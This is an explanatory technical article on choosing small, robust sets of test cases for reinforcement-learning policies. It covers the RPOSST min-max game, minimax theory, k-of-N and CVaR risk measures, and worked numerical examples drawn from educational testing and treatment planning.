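# Choosing robust test cases for machine-learning systems with min-max games against a distribution of policies

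## The problem of judging many policies with few test cases

Developers of machine-learning systems often finish a project with far more trained systems than they can examine properly. This is especially common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The training software saves copies as the system improves, and the developers repeat the run with other settings, so they may end up with dozens or hundreds of versions that all did well in training. Someone then has to choose one to release. Running every version under every condition it might meet in use and comparing the averages usually requires too many resources. Test case selection is the search for a small set of conditions that leads to nearly the same conclusions as the full set.

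One way to choose the test cases comes from game theory. An imaginary adversary looks for the systems that a proposed test would misjudge most, and an algorithm revises the test until the adversary can find only small errors. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach in full for reinforcement learning, with a method called RPOSST, short for "robust population optimization for a small set of test cases". In one experiment, on the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the full test consisted of races against 46 opponents, and RPOSST reduced it to two.

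### Policies, test cases and scores

A policy is any trained system under test, such as a poker program or a simulated racing driver, viewed as a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A test case is one condition, opponent or task on which a tester runs a policy and records a number, such as the share of races won on a wet track or the chips gained against a particular poker program. When chance affects the result, the number is an average over repeated runs and still contains some noise. The pool is the full set of available test cases.

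To compare policies, the tester combines each policy's results into a single test score, a weighted average across the test cases. The weights are non-negative, add up to one, and determine how much each test case counts. If a policy wins 80%, 60% and 10% of its races under three conditions weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its test score is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.60.

The effort of scoring one policy this way grows in direct proportion to the size of the pool. Morrill and colleagues point out that it takes more than computing time, since some test cases are long and some need human testers. The pool can't simply be made small from the start, because a policy released in a popular video game may face hundreds or thousands of different players, and a handful of conditions picked by guesswork may miss what matters about them.

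Their solution is to run the whole pool of test cases once on a limited group of tuning policies. They record the results in a result matrix, with one row per test case and one column per policy. From the matrix they work out a short test, made up of a few weighted test cases, and use it on later candidate policies. This saves runs overall only if there are enough candidates. With 46 test cases and 40 tuning policies, filling the matrix takes 1,840 runs. A two-case test then saves 44 runs per candidate, so the total saved first exceeds 1,840 at the 42nd candidate.

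### Exams from item banks

Educational testers faced a similar problem decades earlier. An exam has room for a few dozen questions, but the mark has to indicate how a student would do on hundreds. According to van der Linden (2005), in *Linear Models for Optimal Test Design*, psychologists for much of the twentieth century wrote one fixed set of questions for one population and might use it for over a decade. This didn't suit individualised teaching, which spread from the early 1970s, because students reached different levels at different times and each needed a test at the right level. Testing organisations began to assemble exams from item banks, which are large stores of questions with measured properties.

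The measured properties come from item response theory. Adema, Boekkooi-Timminga and van der Linden (1991), in *Achievement test construction using 0-1 linear programming*, use a common version in which a single number θ stands for a student's ability. The probability of a right answer to question i is

P_i(θ) = c_i + (1 − c_i) / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ − b_i)))

Here b_i is the question's difficulty, a_i measures how sharply it separates weaker from stronger students, and c_i is the chance that a very weak student guesses right. A statistician can use this formula to calculate how much information a question gives about students at each ability level. In the simplest version of the model (no guessing, and a_i = 1 for every question), the information is P(1 − P). This is largest when P is one half, so a question gives the most information about students who have an even chance of answering it correctly.

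Information adds up across questions, so building an exam can be treated as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no decision for each question. Trying every combination is infeasible because, as Theunissen of the Dutch testing institute CITO noted, a bank of 500 questions allows 2^500 different exams. In 1985 Theunissen formulated the first optimisation model for finding the shortest exam that reached a target amount of information at several chosen ability levels.

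van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga (1989), in *A Maximin Model for Test Design with Practical Constraints*, turned the question around. The designer fixes the number of questions and states only the relative amount of information wanted at each ability level, for instance by spreading 100 chips over the levels. Call the number of chips at level k r_k. The computer then looks for the selection that makes a number z as large as possible while the information at every level k is at least r_k × z. The level where the exam falls furthest short of its share therefore determines z, and extra information anywhere else earns nothing. This is already worst-case reasoning. If an opponent could choose the ability of the next student, and wanted the exam to measure as badly as possible relative to the designer's wishes, the opponent would choose exactly that level. Van der Linden had proposed a related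 minimax principle in a collection by Theunissen, Boekkooi-Timminga and colleagues, where its advantage over the minimal-length criterion was that the information strayed less systematically from its target.

These models worked on problems of realistic size. Adema and colleagues simulated a bank of 600 English questions and asked for a 40-question exam with fixed numbers of vocabulary, grammar and reading questions, 16 multiple-choice questions, and a time limit of 1,500 seconds. Their program took 26.5 seconds on a computer of the period to find a selection within half a percent of the theoretical upper bound. Veldkamp, Matteucci and de Jong (2012) later studied robust test assembly, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated properties of the questions.

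### Why one skill scale is not enough

The same approach can be applied to trained policies by treating each policy as a student and each test case as a question, but describing ability with a single number, θ, doesn't suit every task. A student with a higher θ has at least as good a chance on every question, so every question must rank the students in the same order, apart from luck. That's a fair approximation for many tasks, since a policy that beats a skilled opponent will usually beat an unskilled one too. But Morrill and colleagues note that complicated domains also contain intransitive relationships, in which policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

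Rock, paper, scissors is the smallest example. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) write the game as a table of the row player's losses. The same table is a result matrix if the row player's three moves are the test cases and the column player's three moves are the policies under test. Each entry is then the policy's score, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.

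| Opponent (test case) | Policy: Rock | Policy: Paper | Policy: Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | ½ |

With equal weights on the three opponents, every policy scores ½. But the ranking of the policies changes from row to row, with Paper on top in the first, Scissors in the second and Rock in the third. Giving each policy a single value of θ cannot reproduce all three rankings.

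The table also shows how a short test can misjudge policies. A test against Rock alone gives Paper a score of 1 and Scissors a score of 0, so both are off by half a point. Adding Paper with equal weight changes the scores to ¼ for Rock, ¾ for Paper and ½ for Scissors. The largest error is now ¼, and no other weighting of these two opponents makes it lower. How accurate the test appears depends on which policy it is tried on. It is exactly right about Scissors but wrong about the other two, so a developer who tried it only on Scissors would trust it too much.

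Some versions of item response theory include several abilities, and one of them could represent this cycle. Using it would require choosing the number of abilities and estimating them all, perhaps from only a dozen or so policies. Morrill and colleagues assume neither a single skill nor a statistical model of the responses. They give up the simple formula for information and work directly from the result matrix.

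### Zero-sum games

Without a skill scale, the tester needs another way to prepare for policies that nobody has trained yet, and game theory provides one. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A payoff table describes the whole game, with a row for each action of the first player, a column for each action of the second, and the first player's gain in each cell.

Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, begin with a betting game. One player, Hider, puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. The other, Chooser, picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it.

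| | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 |

If each player must choose a single action, Hider can limit the loss to 1 by always using the left hand, while Chooser can't guarantee any gain. The table therefore doesn't determine where between 0 and 1 Chooser's gain will fall.

The players can close the gap by choosing at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Suppose Hider uses the left hand with probability y. Hider's expected loss is y if Chooser picks left and 2(1 − y) if Chooser picks right. Hider minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, at y = 2/3. The expected loss is then 2/3 whatever Chooser does. By the same calculation, Chooser can guarantee an expected gain of 2/3 by picking left with probability 2/3. Because the two guarantees are equal, 2/3 is the value of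 the game.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens when the table is finite. The result is the minimax theorem. For a payoff table A, with x and y standing for the two players' mixed strategies, it reads

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = V = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy)

where xᵀAy is the expected payoff and V the value. The result was not obvious at the time: according to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel had suspected that some games have no value even when the players may randomise. Freund and Schapire explain the theorem through the order of play. One would expect an advantage for the player who moves second and already knows the other's strategy, but a player who announces the right mixed strategy in advance does no worse than V. This matters to a tester, who has to settle on a test before the policies arrive. The theorem does depend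 on mixing, though. When the players can only make single, definite choices the order can matter, as the gap in the coin game showed.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If Hider uses the left hand with probability 0.6, Chooser expects 0.6 coins from the left hand and 0.8 from the right, so the best response is to pick the right hand. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are the ones that secure the value.

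An approximate solution is often good enough in practice. At 0.6, Hider risks an expected loss of 0.8, about 0.13 more than the value, and moving to 0.65 cuts the excess to about 0.03. An approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies that each come within a small stated amount of guaranteeing the value. Linear programming can find an exact solution, but Freund and Schapire note that the table may be too large for that, or unknown to the player. They show that a suitable learning rule gets as close to the value as one likes if the game is repeated enough times, because its regret per round (how much more it lost than the best fixed choice in hindsight would have) becomes negligible.

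### Two ways to set up the game

In RPOSST, the tester takes Hider's role and chooses test cases and weights, while the adversary chooses policies. The adversary's payoff is the test error, which is the gap between a policy's score on the short test and the score it would have earned on the full one. This payoff depends on how badly the short test misjudges a policy, regardless of whether the policy is good. In the rock, paper, scissors example, an adversary facing the two-opponent test would pick Rock or Paper rather than Scissors.

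Other researchers use a different game, in which one player chooses test cases that make a policy do badly and the other looks for a policy that does well on all of them. The mathematics is closely related, but the two games reward different test cases. For example, if a fourth opponent beat Rock, Paper and Scissors every time, a player who wants failures would choose it, but a tester deciding which of the three to release would learn nothing from it.

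## The game between a tester and an adversary who picks policies

The tester and the adversary in RPOSST only look up numbers that the developer has already collected in the result matrix, so the game needs no further races or poker hands.

### The inputs and the test error

Besides the matrix, the developer must supply the test size m (the number of test cases in the short test) and a distribution that describes the developer's uncertainty. The developer can also name test cases that the short test must include.

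To write the test error as a formula, let R_ij be the result of policy j on test case i. The target weighting gives each test case in the pool a weight w_i, and the short test gives it a weight v_i, which is zero for every test case outside the chosen m. The error for policy j is then

error = | Σ_i v_i R_ij − Σ_i w_i R_ij |

where the first sum is the policy's score on the short test and the second is its score under the target weighting. Scoring a policy too high costs the tester as much as scoring it too low by the same amount.

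Morrill and colleagues use this absolute difference in their experiments, but their method accepts any convex function of the two scores, such as the squared difference. With a convex function, blending two weightings of the same test cases never gives an error larger than the corresponding average of their errors. So for a fixed group of test cases, weights that no small change can improve are the best overall. The choice of group doesn't have this property, because an equal blend of a test on c1 and c2 with a test on c2 and c3 uses three test cases, and m = 2 allows only two. RPOSST therefore finds weights for each possible group separately. With 46 opponents and m = 2, there are 1,035 pairs.

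### Future policies and future priorities

The adversary stands for two things the developer doesn't know when composing the short test. One is which policies will appear later. Morrill and colleagues give the example of a racing game whose developers have done two training runs. One run produced aggressive drivers that tend to collide with other cars, and the other produced more polite ones. Nobody knows yet which type will suit the game, so the short test has to be accurate for both, and the developers should include drivers from both runs among the tuning policies.

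The tuning policies stand in for the candidate policies, which may not exist yet. Morrill and colleagues recommend a varied set that includes both weak and strong policies, preferably from the same kind of training that will produce the candidates. Copies saved at different stages of a training run meet these criteria. Extreme policies are particularly useful because convexity limits the error for candidates that fall between them. If a candidate's result on every test case is halfway between those of two tuning policies, its error is at most the average of theirs.

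Developers of language models face the same two-stage problem when they choose benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, picks a few benchmarks using models that already have scores, then predicts a new model's remaining scores from its results on those few. This worked well on a table of 5,452 models and 57 exam subjects. Based on the correlations in the data, five subjects were expected to explain 92% of the variation in the other scores, and they did so for models held out from the selection. On a much sparser table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, the same calculation gave an estimate of 76%, but the predictions for held-out models were slightly worse than guessing the average. A short test can look accurate on the policies used to build it and be useless on new ones, at least when the developer has few results to work from.

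The other unknown is what the developers will care about. In the racing example, some test cases penalise a driver for leaving the track. The game's designers might later ask for fewer such infractions or decide to allow riskier driving. Either decision would change the target weighting, and so the score that the short test is supposed to reproduce. Morrill and colleagues therefore include two target weightings, one with more weight on the off-track test cases and one with less, and require accuracy under both.

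Some evidence suggests that such changes can alter which system ranks first. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) ranked 4,576 language models from a public leaderboard under 10,000 random sets of weights on its six benchmarks. The top model under equal weights lost first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models ranked first at least once. Some of the weightings were very uneven. When they kept the weights closer to equal, the leader changed in only 12% of the draws, which is probably a better guide to the effect of an ordinary change of priorities.

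The uncertainty distribution assigns a probability to each pair of a tuning policy and a target weighting. With 40 tuning policies and two target weightings, there are 80 pairs. Because each pair has its own probability, the developer can represent a connection between the two unknowns, for example that aggressive drivers are more likely to be candidates if the designers relax the rules.

In their experiments, Morrill and colleagues gave every pair the same probability and used four target weightings. One was the plain average over the pool. The other three put progressively more weight on test cases where the tuning policies had done badly.

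### One round of the game

Each round has four moves:

1. The tester chooses m test cases and their weights.
2. The program draws N pairs of a policy and a target weighting from the uncertainty distribution.
3. The adversary picks the k pairs with the largest test errors.
4. The program draws one of those k pairs at random. The adversary gains its test error and the tester loses the same amount.

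The tester then revises the weights before the next round. The numbers k and N control how pessimistic the game is. The examples below use the most pessimistic setting, where the adversary can choose any pair with positive probability, so the exact probabilities don't matter.

Chen and Bowling (2012) introduced the game in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* to find good decision rules rather than good tests. One of their motivating cases was a treatment plan for patients who respond differently to the same drug. The adversary selects unfavourable patients, and the decision maker then has to follow a single plan without knowing which patient they face. Morrill and colleagues kept this structure but substituted a short test for the treatment plan, and a policy with a target weighting for the patient.

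### A small game with an exact solution

Suppose the pool has three test cases, the developer has three tuning policies, and the short test may contain two test cases. The target weighting is the plain average.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| c2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| c3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Target score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Consider the pair c2 and c3, with weight x on c2 and 1 − x on c3. The short test then gives A a score of 0.8x, B a score of 0.8 − 0.7x, and C a score of 0.4 − 0.1x. Subtracting the target scores gives the three errors:

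- A: | 0.8x − 0.6 |
- B: | 0.3 − 0.7x |
- C: | 0.1 − 0.1x |

When x is between 3/7 and 3/4, the short test scores both A and B too low. Moving weight onto c2 reduces the error on A but increases the error on B. The adversary will choose whichever error is larger, so the tester does best by making them equal:

0.6 − 0.8x = 0.7x − 0.3, which gives x = 0.6

With weights of 0.6 on c2 and 0.4 on c3, the errors are 0.12 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.04 for C. The error on A is more than 0.25 when x is below 3/7, and the error on B is more than 0.22 when x is above 3/4, so no other weights for this pair can match 0.12.

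The same calculation for the other two pairs gives higher figures.

| Pair | Best weights | Largest error | Largest error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2 and c3 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| c1 and c3 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| c1 and c2 | 2/7 and 5/7 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the first two pairs tie at 0.20, and their mean errors also tie, at 0.10. The pairs differ only after the tester adjusts the weights, which is a good reason to choose the test cases and the weights together.

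### The adversary's mix

The adversary has to mix A and B. If the tester knew in advance which policy the adversary would pick, it could score that policy exactly by setting x = 0.75 for A or x = 3/7 for B.

Let q be the probability of A and 1 − q the probability of B. For x between 3/7 and 3/4, the expected error is

q(0.6 − 0.8x) + (1 − q)(0.7x − 0.3)

The terms containing x add up to (0.7 − 1.5q)x, which is zero when q = 7/15. So if the adversary plays A with probability 7/15 and B with probability 8/15, the expected error is 0.12 for every x in this range and higher outside it. The tester can guarantee an error of at most 0.12, and the adversary can guarantee an expected error of at least 0.12, so the value of the game for this pair of test cases is 0.12.

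Policy C has probability zero in the mix. Its error at the solution is only 0.04, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. If the developer deleted C from the matrix, RPOSST would still choose the same short test.

Statisticians use the same construction when they treat nature as an opponent, and they call the equilibrium mix a least favorable prior. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that the minimax choice is always a best reply to that prior. But a best reply isn't necessarily minimax. In the example, x = 0.75 gives the same expected error as x = 0.6 against the 7/15 and 8/15 mix, but its error on policy B is 0.225. A tester who knew the adversary's mix and picked any best reply to it could therefore end up with a poor test.

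### Who sees what before moving

For a fixed pair of test cases, the order in which the players commit doesn't matter, as long as the adversary can randomise over policies. The value is 0.12 either way. The tester doesn't need to randomise over weights, because choosing at random between two weightings of c2 and c3 gives an expected error at least as large as using the average of the two.

In the main version of RPOSST, the adversary sees which test cases the tester has selected before choosing a policy. If the adversary couldn't see them, the tester would do better to pick the pair of test cases at random. For example, the tester could use c2 and c3 with probability 7/17, with weights of 3/7 and 4/7. This scores B exactly and is off by 0.257 on A. The rest of the time, the tester would use c1 and c3 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which scores A exactly and is off by 0.18 on B. The expected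 error is then about 0.106 on either policy, which is less than 0.12.

If the tester randomises, two candidates may get different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. Morrill and colleagues therefore concentrate on the version with a fixed test, even though it makes the adversary stronger.

### When the priorities may change

So far the adversary has had only one target weighting. Suppose c1 is the test case that penalises leaving the track, and the designers may later decide to give it twice the weight of each other test case. The adversary can now also use target weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, under which A should score 0.70, B 0.525 and C 0.275.

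The old solution gives A a score of 0.48, 0.22 below the new target. Changing the weights on c2 and c3 to 0.65 and 0.35 reduces the largest error to 0.18, but c1 and c3 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 keep it at 0.15 under both target weightings. The tester should therefore switch pairs. If the designers never change their priorities, the largest error will be 0.03 higher than it would have been without the switch.

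### The price of robustness

Guarding against the worst policy usually means accepting a higher average error. Bertsimas and Sim (2004) called this kind of trade-off "the price of robustness" in optimisation with uncertain data, where the planner accepts a suboptimal result on the expected data for protection if the data change.

In the three-policy example, with the plain average as the only target, changing the weights on c2 and c3 from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.25 lowers the mean error from 0.093 to 0.083 but raises the largest error from 0.12 to 0.225. A tester who cared only about the mean error could lower it further by switching to c1 and c3.

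| Test | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| c2 and c3, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.093 | 0.12 |
| c2 and c3, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.083 | 0.225 |
| c1 and c3, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.067 | 0.18 |

The last row shows the lowest mean error that any two test cases can achieve. The robust test's mean error is about 0.027 higher than that row's, but its largest error is 0.06 lower.

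Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of candidates. If policies like A, B and C turn up equally often, the test in the last row will be more accurate on average. If most candidates resemble B, that test will be off by 0.18 nearly every time, while the robust test will be off by 0.12.

The developer also uses the scores to choose one policy. The test with the lowest mean error ranks B above A, so a developer who relied on it would release the wrong policy. The test in the third row ranks C above B. Only the robust test ranks all three correctly, partly by luck. An error of up to 0.12 in either direction can reverse the order of any two policies whose true scores differ by less than 0.24, and A and B are only 0.10 apart. They stay in the right order because the robust test scores both too low by the same amount. RPOSST minimises errors in scores, so a developer who needs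 a reliable ranking of closely matched policies has to check how large those errors are compared with the gaps between the policies.

Averaging is nonetheless more common. Smola, for example, judges a selection of benchmarks by its total squared error over all held-out models, so a few models with unusual strengths have little influence on which benchmarks look best. That makes sense for filling in missing leaderboard entries, but it is riskier for a developer who will release a single policy, because that policy may be one of the unusual ones. Chen and Bowling had the same worry about patients, since a treatment plan with the best average result can still fail a substantial minority of them. They also criticized planning purely for the worst case, because it ignores how likely that case is.

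## How pessimistic the adversary is allowed to be

A worst-case adversary ignores how likely each pair is, so if a developer adds one bizarre policy to 40 ordinary ones, the short test may fit the bizarre one at the expense of the rest. Minimising the average error instead relies on the mix of tuning policies, and Morrill and colleagues warn that this can lead to large errors if the candidates arrive in a different mix. Many developers will want something in between, which they can get by choosing k and N.

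### Percentile measures

For a given short test, rank the pairs from the largest error to the smallest. Let x stand for a position in this ranking, from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), and let y(x) be the error at that position. Each pair takes up a stretch of the ranking as long as its probability. A percentile measure spreads a total weight of one over the positions, and the tester minimises the weighted average of the errors. If g(x) is the density of the weight at position x, this average is

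loss = ∫ y(x) g(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1

Chen and Bowling introduced this definition because it covers most of the criteria that other researchers were already using:

| Criterion | Where the weight goes |
|---|---|
| Average | Equally over all positions |
| Worst case | All at position 0 |
| Value at risk at 10% | All at position 0.1 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10% | Equally over positions 0 to 0.1, none elsewhere |

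The last two criteria come from finance, where analysts use them to describe portfolio risk. Value at risk at 10% is the error that the test exceeds for only a tenth of the pairs. CVaR at 10% is the average error within that worst tenth.

### Why a single percentile is hard to optimise

Value at risk can be hard to optimize and ignores the largest errors, though it seems a natural compromise because a developer might well ask for a test that is accurate for 90% of the pairs. In the three-policy example, suppose the test uses c2 and c3, and the developer cares only about the middle one of the three errors, so one policy may be badly misjudged. With a weight of 0.5 on c2, the errors are 0.20 for A and 0.05 for both B and C, so the middle error is 0.05. Raising the weight to 0.6 increases the middle error to 0.12, but raising the weight further, to 7/9, reduces the error to about 0.02. An algorithm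 that starts from equal weights and only makes small improvements will never reach that solution. The solution also has an error of 0.24 on policy B, which the criterion ignores.

With two weights, a computer can try every value in small steps. In larger problems, each choice of which pairs to sacrifice can create its own dip in the loss, and there are about 10^20 ways to choose 15 pairs out of 148. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025), Benati and Rizzi proved in 2007 that optimising value at risk is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

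Chen and Bowling cite a similar result by Delage for Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. When the rewards or the chances of moving from one state to another are uncertain, finding the best plan for one fixed percentile is NP-hard in general, even over a few steps. Researchers have tried to avoid this difficulty by planning for the worst case within a restricted set of possibilities. According to *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these sets tend to be too large, which makes the plans overly conservative.

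### Drawing N pairs and keeping the worst k

Chen and Bowling's solution was to change the criterion. Their k-of-N measure is the percentile measure that results when the adversary keeps the worst k of N random pairs, as in each round of the game. The tester's expected loss against the best adversary equals the loss under that measure, so solving the game also solves the optimisation problem.

The density follows from asking when a pair survives the adversary's selection. A pair at position x is among the worst k only if fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws are worse. Each of those draws is worse with probability x. The chance of survival is therefore the probability that N − 1 independent trials, each with success probability x, produce at most k − 1 successes. Statisticians write this as 1 − I_x(k, N − k), where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. Chen and Bowling's formula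 for the density is

g(x) ∝ 1 − I_x(k, N − k)

and the missing constant is N/k, which makes the total weight equal to one.

For k = 1, the pair survives only if all the other N − 1 draws are better. This has probability (1 − x)^(N−1), so

g(x) = N(1 − x)^(N−1)

When N = 1, the density is 1 everywhere and the criterion is the plain average. Larger values of N put more weight on the worst pairs. The worst fraction f of the pairs carries 1 − (1 − f)^N of the total weight.

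| Setting | Density at the worst end | Average position of the selected pair | Weight on the worst 1% | Weight on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 10% |
| 1-of-10 | 10 | 0.09 | 10% | 65% |
| 1-of-100 | 100 | 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The ratio k/N determines roughly how far up the ranking the weight extends, and N determines how sharply it drops off. For example, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 both have a ratio of 20%, but 1-of-5 puts 33% of its weight on pairs outside the worst fifth, compared with 11% for 10-of-50.

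These measures are easier to optimise than value at risk because they are convex in the test weights. For any one draw, the average of the k worst errors is the largest average of any k of the N errors. Each of those averages is a convex function of the weights, and the maximum of several convex functions is also convex. So for a fixed group of test cases, every local minimum is a global minimum, and a regret-minimising algorithm can get as close to the best weights as the developer's time allows.

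Chen and Bowling also proved, more generally, that the best plan can be approximated efficiently for any percentile measure whose density never rises from the worst position to the best, under mild smoothness conditions. Under such a measure, a worse outcome never counts for less than a better one. The average and CVaR both meet this condition. Value at risk at 10% doesn't, because it puts all its weight on the tenth percentile and none on anything worse. Chen and Bowling conjectured that some form of the condition is also necessary.

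*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) lists even optimizing the plain average as NP-hard when the decision maker faces one fixed but unknown set of transition probabilities. This doesn't contradict Chen and Bowling's guarantee that their original problem can be solved efficiently, because the guarantee assumes a fixed number of steps. With 9 states and 3 actions, their formula gives 6,813 possible situations over three steps, but about 134 million over six. RPOSST avoids this difficulty because the tester makes a single decision about weights.

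### Conditional value at risk

If N grows while k/N stays fixed at a fraction η, the density approaches a step function equal to 1/η for positions below η and zero above, which gives CVaR at level η. A finite N gives a slightly milder criterion. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) studied the same calculation as a way of training models on random batches of data. They proved that the expected average of the k worst losses in a batch of N is at most the true CVaR, and that the gap is at most of order B/√k, where B is the range of possible losses. In their experiments on image classification, the gap became negligible with batches as small as 10.

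Levy and colleagues use another definition of CVaR, which helps in choosing η. The adversary may change the probabilities of the pairs in any way, as long as it multiplies none of them by more than 1/η. CVaR is the highest average error it can reach within this limit. So if a developer believes that no pair will be more than five times as common in future as in the uncertainty distribution, setting η to 20% covers every mix the developer considers possible.

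When the uncertainty distribution contains a finite number of pairs, the program can calculate CVaR exactly, without drawing samples. Morrill and colleagues give the rule:

1. Sort the pairs from the largest error to the smallest.
2. Give each pair in turn its full probability, until the total reaches η. The last pair to receive anything gets only what is left.
3. Divide all these amounts by η so that they add up to one.

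With 37 tuning policies and four target weightings, there are 148 equally likely pairs, each with a probability of about 0.00676. At η = 1%, the pair with the largest error receives its full 0.00676, and the pair with the next largest error receives the remaining 0.00324. Dividing by η gives weights of 0.68 and 0.32. If the two errors were 0.12 and 0.10, the loss would be about 0.114. The other 146 pairs contribute nothing, although any of them may become one of the two worst when the tester changes the test.

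The same 148 pairs show how the k-of-N measures approach this limit:

| Criterion | Worst pair | Second worst | Third worst | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 (average) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| 1-of-100 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10-of-1000 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| CVaR at 1% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact rule makes the procedure deterministic, so two developers with the same matrix and settings get the same short test. Morrill and colleagues set η to 1% in their experiments to be slightly less pessimistic than the worst case. The difference depends on the number of pairs. With 100 or fewer equally likely pairs, each has at least 1% of the probability, so the criterion considers only the worst pair and is identical to the worst case.

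Changing η doesn't always change the best test, either. In the three-policy example, with equally likely policies and the plain average as the only target, the worst-case test remains the best choice for every η up to about 0.53. Above that, c1 and c3 work better. At η = 0.6, their best weights are 0.625 and 0.375, and the errors are 0.025 for A, 0.175 for B and 0.025 for C.

### Treatment plans for uncertain patients

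Chen and Bowling tested their measures on a simplified model of diabetes care. A simulated patient eats three meals a day and injects one of three doses of insulin at each. The model's nine states combine the patient's blood glucose level with the size of the meal. A good plan keeps glucose in the middle range all day. Chen and Bowling drew the rewards and transition probabilities at random for each patient, along with a factor that made some patients respond to insulin less predictably than others.

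They computed plans for 1-of-1, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50, plus a fourth plan that was optimal for the average patient, a single model with every uncertain number set to its mean. They then tested all four on more than 10,000 simulated patients. The plan for the average patient did badly across the population, and the 1-of-1 plan improved on it almost everywhere. Replacing a varied group with one typical member can therefore produce a poor plan. The 1-of-1 plan also relies on an average, but it averages the results across varied patients instead of averaging the patients first.

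The two more pessimistic plans, 1-of-5 and 10-of-50, did better than 1-of-1 for the patients with the worst outcomes and somewhat worse for the others. Compared with 1-of-5, the 10-of-50 plan did worse for patients with good outcomes and only slightly better for the worst 20%. This is consistent with the densities, because 1-of-5 still puts a third of its weight outside the worst 20%. The tradeoff doesn't look very attractive in this case, and a developer who knows only the ratio k/N could easily overlook it.

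### Pessimism about what a reward might be

A later study used k-of-N to decide how a system should act in unfamiliar situations. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards in a task with handwritten digits. The system earned 1 point for naming a digit correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. It could also choose to ask for help, which always earned 0.25. (The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published a later version in 2025; the figures here are from the 2021 one.)

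Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed the system pictures of clothing. No digit is the right answer for a boot, but the networks had not been trained on clothing, so their reward predictions differed. In each round the algorithm drew N networks and improved the system's choices under the k least favourable predictions. The networks' predictions agreed on the reward for asking for help, so that option looked safe even under the least favourable ones.

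When the algorithm treated each picture as a separate problem, the 1-of-20 version asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures, 46 times as often as a system that trusted a single network. It also asked for help on 68% of the letters, and many of the letters it tried to name looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". On ordinary digits, it asked for help only about 2% of the time, so its pessimism led to few requests where the networks were confident.

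The effect was much weaker when the algorithm had to find one set of choices for all the clothing pictures together, and the 1-of-20 version asked for help on only 29% of them. The adversary had to pick networks that were bad on average over thousands of pictures, and such a network may still be favourable for a particular picture. Averaging results before applying the pessimism can similarly hide cases that an adversary would have found.

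The researchers also built a small driving task. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, but in the new situation they could appear on the road. Systems trained with more pessimistic settings drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the least pessimistic ones nearly always drove at full speed. Some of the networks also applied the penalty for hitting obstacles in ditches to obstacles on the road, and the adversary could choose those networks.

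This worked only because the harmful possibility was already present among the networks. In another version of the digit task, with noise added to the rewards, Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the networks on 1% of the digit pictures. More pessimistic settings then produced no extra caution, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help gave a small, steady reward. With 10% of the pictures, more pessimistic settings increased caution again, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. The researchers conclude that whether a robust system is cautious depends critically on the uncertainty distribution.

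### Choosing a setting for a short test

For a short test, k = N gives the lowest average error on the tuning policies but no protection if the mix of candidates changes. CVaR at 20%, for example, protects against moderate changes but makes the test somewhat less accurate for the expected mix. At settings close to the worst case, a few pairs determine the whole test. This may be a poor use of the data if those pairs' results come from a few noisy races, because the largest of many noisy errors is often large partly by chance. A developer who wants a very pessimistic setting should probably repeat the runs behind the worst pairs before trusting the result.

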